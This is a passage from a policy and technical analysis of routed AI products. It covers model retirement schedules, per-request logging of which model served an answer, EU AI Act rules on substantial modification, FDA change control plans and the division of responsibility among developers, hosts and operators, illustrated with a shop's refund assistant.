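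OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. An operator's software can read a model's shutdown date from the API and raise an alarm. OpenAI also scheduled its stored, reusable prompts and its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, so an operator that relied on both could lose its system prompt and its test results on the same day.

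### The record of each answer

The shop has to know which configuration gave each answer to check the argument later. In the example below, a customer asks for a refund on a pesticide, Fable 5.1 declines before writing anything, and Opus 5 answers through Anthropic's own fallback.

| Field | Example | Where the shop gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved set in force | Version 12 | Its own records |
| Requested model | Fable 5.1 | Its own request |
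| Serving model | Opus 5 | API response |
| Host | Anthropic's API | Gateway log |
| Model version | Full identifier of Opus 5 | API response |
| Precision and serving software | Unknown | Not in the documented response |
| Prompt and tools | A hash of each | Its own software |
| Shop's classifier | Version 2.3, answered in time | Its own software |
| Anthropic's classifier | Version unknown | Not in the documented response |
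| Reason for the route | Complicated request; Fable declined | Router log and API response |
| Handover | Opus read two earlier turns by Fable | Conversation log |
| Action | $40 refund, item 1 | Payment server |

An API response can contain more information than many products log. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation describes a usage record with an entry for every model that attempted the request. When a streamed answer switches models partway, the opening message still contains the first model's name, so a logger that reads only that message records the wrong serving model. The logger has to take the name from the handover marker or the final usage record.

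The record may also lack the reason for a redirect. A refusal from Fable may include a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", but Anthropic fills in this field only when the final result is a refusal. If Opus answers, the shop learns that Fable declined but not which subject caused it. An operator can log the category by catching the refusal in its own software and then calling Opus itself, though this takes more work than the built-in fallback.

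OpenAI's request logs also show which model replied after a Codex redirect, but the model's name does not identify the host's precision or the version of the monitor that caused the redirect. An operator can record the time and host of each request and compare them with the supplier's announcements. This would have helped in August, when Anthropic updated its biology classifier on some platforms before others, but it can't detect unannounced changes.

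Each record goes into one of three groups:

- **Matched:** every field agrees with the approved set.
- **Outside the set:** at least one field disagrees.
- **Unresolved:** no field disagrees, but some are missing.

A single record in the second group disproves the claim that no request can reach an unlisted route. Nearly all the other records will be unresolved, because today's APIs don't return the precision or the supplier's classifier version. The shop should count these records as unresolved instead of treating a familiar model name as a match. The shop cannot tell from a log whether a host is lying about the model, so detecting that requires the statistical tests described earlier.

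Storage is a minor obstacle, since 10 million requests a year take up 10 gigabytes at one kilobyte per record. The shop can delete customers' messages after a week, as its privacy notice promises, and keep the technical fields for longer. But it needs to classify each request before deleting the text, or it won't be able to tell later whether the pair (*c*, *r*) was in the set.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

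The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain regulated products. The refund assistant almost certainly falls outside these rules, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses doesn't include customer refunds, but a tool that ranks job applicants for the same shop would fall under them.

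*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028.

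Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A company that builds an applicant-ranking tool from rented models is therefore the provider in this sense, while the host of those models usually is not.

Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment tools, the provider does this without an outside body. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but its recital on those amendments does not mention this rule.

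*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE adds that under the EU's general product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on parts that a change does not affect. If the same approach applies here, a provider that replaces one model could keep its evidence about the payment limits or the log.

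Article 43 also expressly exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE interprets this to mean that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The Act's logging rules are consistent with the record described above but less specific. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, including those that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these articles names a field for the serving model, but there is a strong argument that a routed system must record it to meet Article 12's purpose, because otherwise nobody could tell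 which model was involved in a failure.

### Routing within a declared pool

The Act does not specify whether switching between models is a modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject. The second column below is therefore partly interpretation, as the third column shows.

| Event in a high-risk system | Substantial modification? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
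| A request goes to another model that the first assessment covered | Probably not | Interpretation of Article 3(23) |
| The router retrains itself within limits set in advance | Probably not | Interpretation of Article 43(4) |
| The provider adds an unforeseen model that affects compliance | Yes | Text of Article 3(23) |
| The supplier replaces the model behind a name | Unsettled | CERRE treats a similar case as open |
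| A deployer uses the system for a different high-risk purpose | Yes, unless the first assessment planned for it | Text of Article 3(23) |

The first answer is the better reading because the definition already excludes anything that the first assessment foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. On this reading, a declared pool is part of the system that the provider assessed, so choosing from it is normal operation. The main argument against this is that the express exemption covers only systems that continue to learn, and a pool of fixed models does not. The European Commission's *Recital 128* also lists a "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example of what can require a new assessment.

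A provider that declares a pool of models has to assess the configurations in it, not just list them. If it assessed one model and wrote "or any equivalent model" in its documentation, the other configurations remain unassessed. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but reduces the need for reassessments later.

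A supplier's unannounced update is harder to assess. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. If the host makes the swap and the vendor never learns of it, the vendor cannot make that judgement.

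Testing a new model on a few users raises a similar problem. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for real-world testing, which includes a testing plan and informed consent. CERRE considers it unclear whether sending some users to an updated version counts as research or as deployment of a modified system, so limiting an experiment to 1% of users may not make it exempt.

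Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on all the provider's duties. Suppose the shop buys the applicant-ranking tool and adds its own fallback through a gateway, a change not foreseen in the vendor's assessment. If the fallback affects accuracy or bias enough to put compliance in question, the shop has probably become the provider. The vendor must then cooperate by supplying information and technical access, but the Act doesn't appear to require the shop to tell the vendor about the change.

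### Predetermined change control plans

US medical device law offers a more direct way to approve future changes. In December 2022, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on benefits and risks.

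The refund assistant is not a medical device, but the shop could write a plan of the same kind for retired models.

| Part of the plan | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Changes | Replace a retired large model with its developer's named successor, with the same tools and permissions |
| Protocol | 3,000 clean refund tests on each host, tests after handovers, a forced failover; staff approve refunds until all pass |
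| Effects | The successor may promise refunds more readily; the payment server still refuses any above $200 |

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's change control plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a recruitment tool in the EU assesses its own plan. The American plans also aren't limited to devices that continue to learn. Both systems require the manufacturer or provider to set bounds in advance, and neither approves whatever model a supplier releases next. A medical manufacturer could presumably have a fixed pool of models assessed as part of its device and then route among them, but it would struggle to describe a successor that its supplier has not yet announced.

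A plan can also be too narrow to cover an update's effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where system A estimates the risk of an operation, and systems B and C use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to watch for complications. A planned update improves A's accuracy for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, and B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. C can then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. In a routed product, the shop would have to retest the fallback after an approved update to the router or the main model, because the update can change the requests and conversations that the fallback receives.

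Small changes can also add up. Suppose the shop's failure rate is 0.05% and its plan allows each new model to be worse by up to 0.02 percentage points. After three replacements the rate could be 0.11%, above the limit, even though each replacement followed the plan. The shop can prevent this by testing every new model against the original limit as well as against its predecessor. CERRE suggests that regulators consider a similar periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It otherwise recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from this exclusion, gave CERRE's project support or input, though the report states that its author's views are independent.

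### Who is responsible for the combination

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet these duties, developers document their models for the companies that build on them and report on the safety of each model that could pose systemic risks. These duties cover each model separately, so a pool of three models from three developers may come with three good sets of documents, none of which describes the router, the operator's prompt or a handover from one developer's model to another's.

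An operator does not take on a developer's duties merely by routing requests. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, modifying a model can create a new one if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Routing chooses between finished models and changes no weights, so on any natural reading it falls far below that threshold. Even a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

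| Organisation | What its duties cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model | The operator's router, prompt and other models |
| Host | The service in its contract | Other hosts and the choice between them |
| Operator | The product, including every route | Nothing that a customer can reach |

Under the Act, an operator that sells a high-risk system as its own must assess the whole system, so the last row is a legal requirement for these products. Article 25 also requires a written agreement in which suppliers specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. CERRE notes a possible conflict, since a supplier can avoid one duty to cooperate by forbidding high-risk uses of its system, but the rule on written agreements has no such exception.

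Supervision also depends on who developed the models. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. An operator that rents all its models will therefore usually answer to a national authority. The recital that explains this rule does not mention products that use the developer's own model as the main one and a competitor's as the fallback. The rule could mean that the AI Office loses its exclusive role once the pool includes an outside model, or that supervision depends on who developed the main model.

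The high-risk regime's provisions that help with suppliers don't cover the refund assistant, so the shop has to get what it needs by contract. It should ask each host for notice before any change to the weights, precision or classifiers, and for version identifiers in every response. A small shop may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. If a host refuses, the shop can remove that route's permission to pay refunds.
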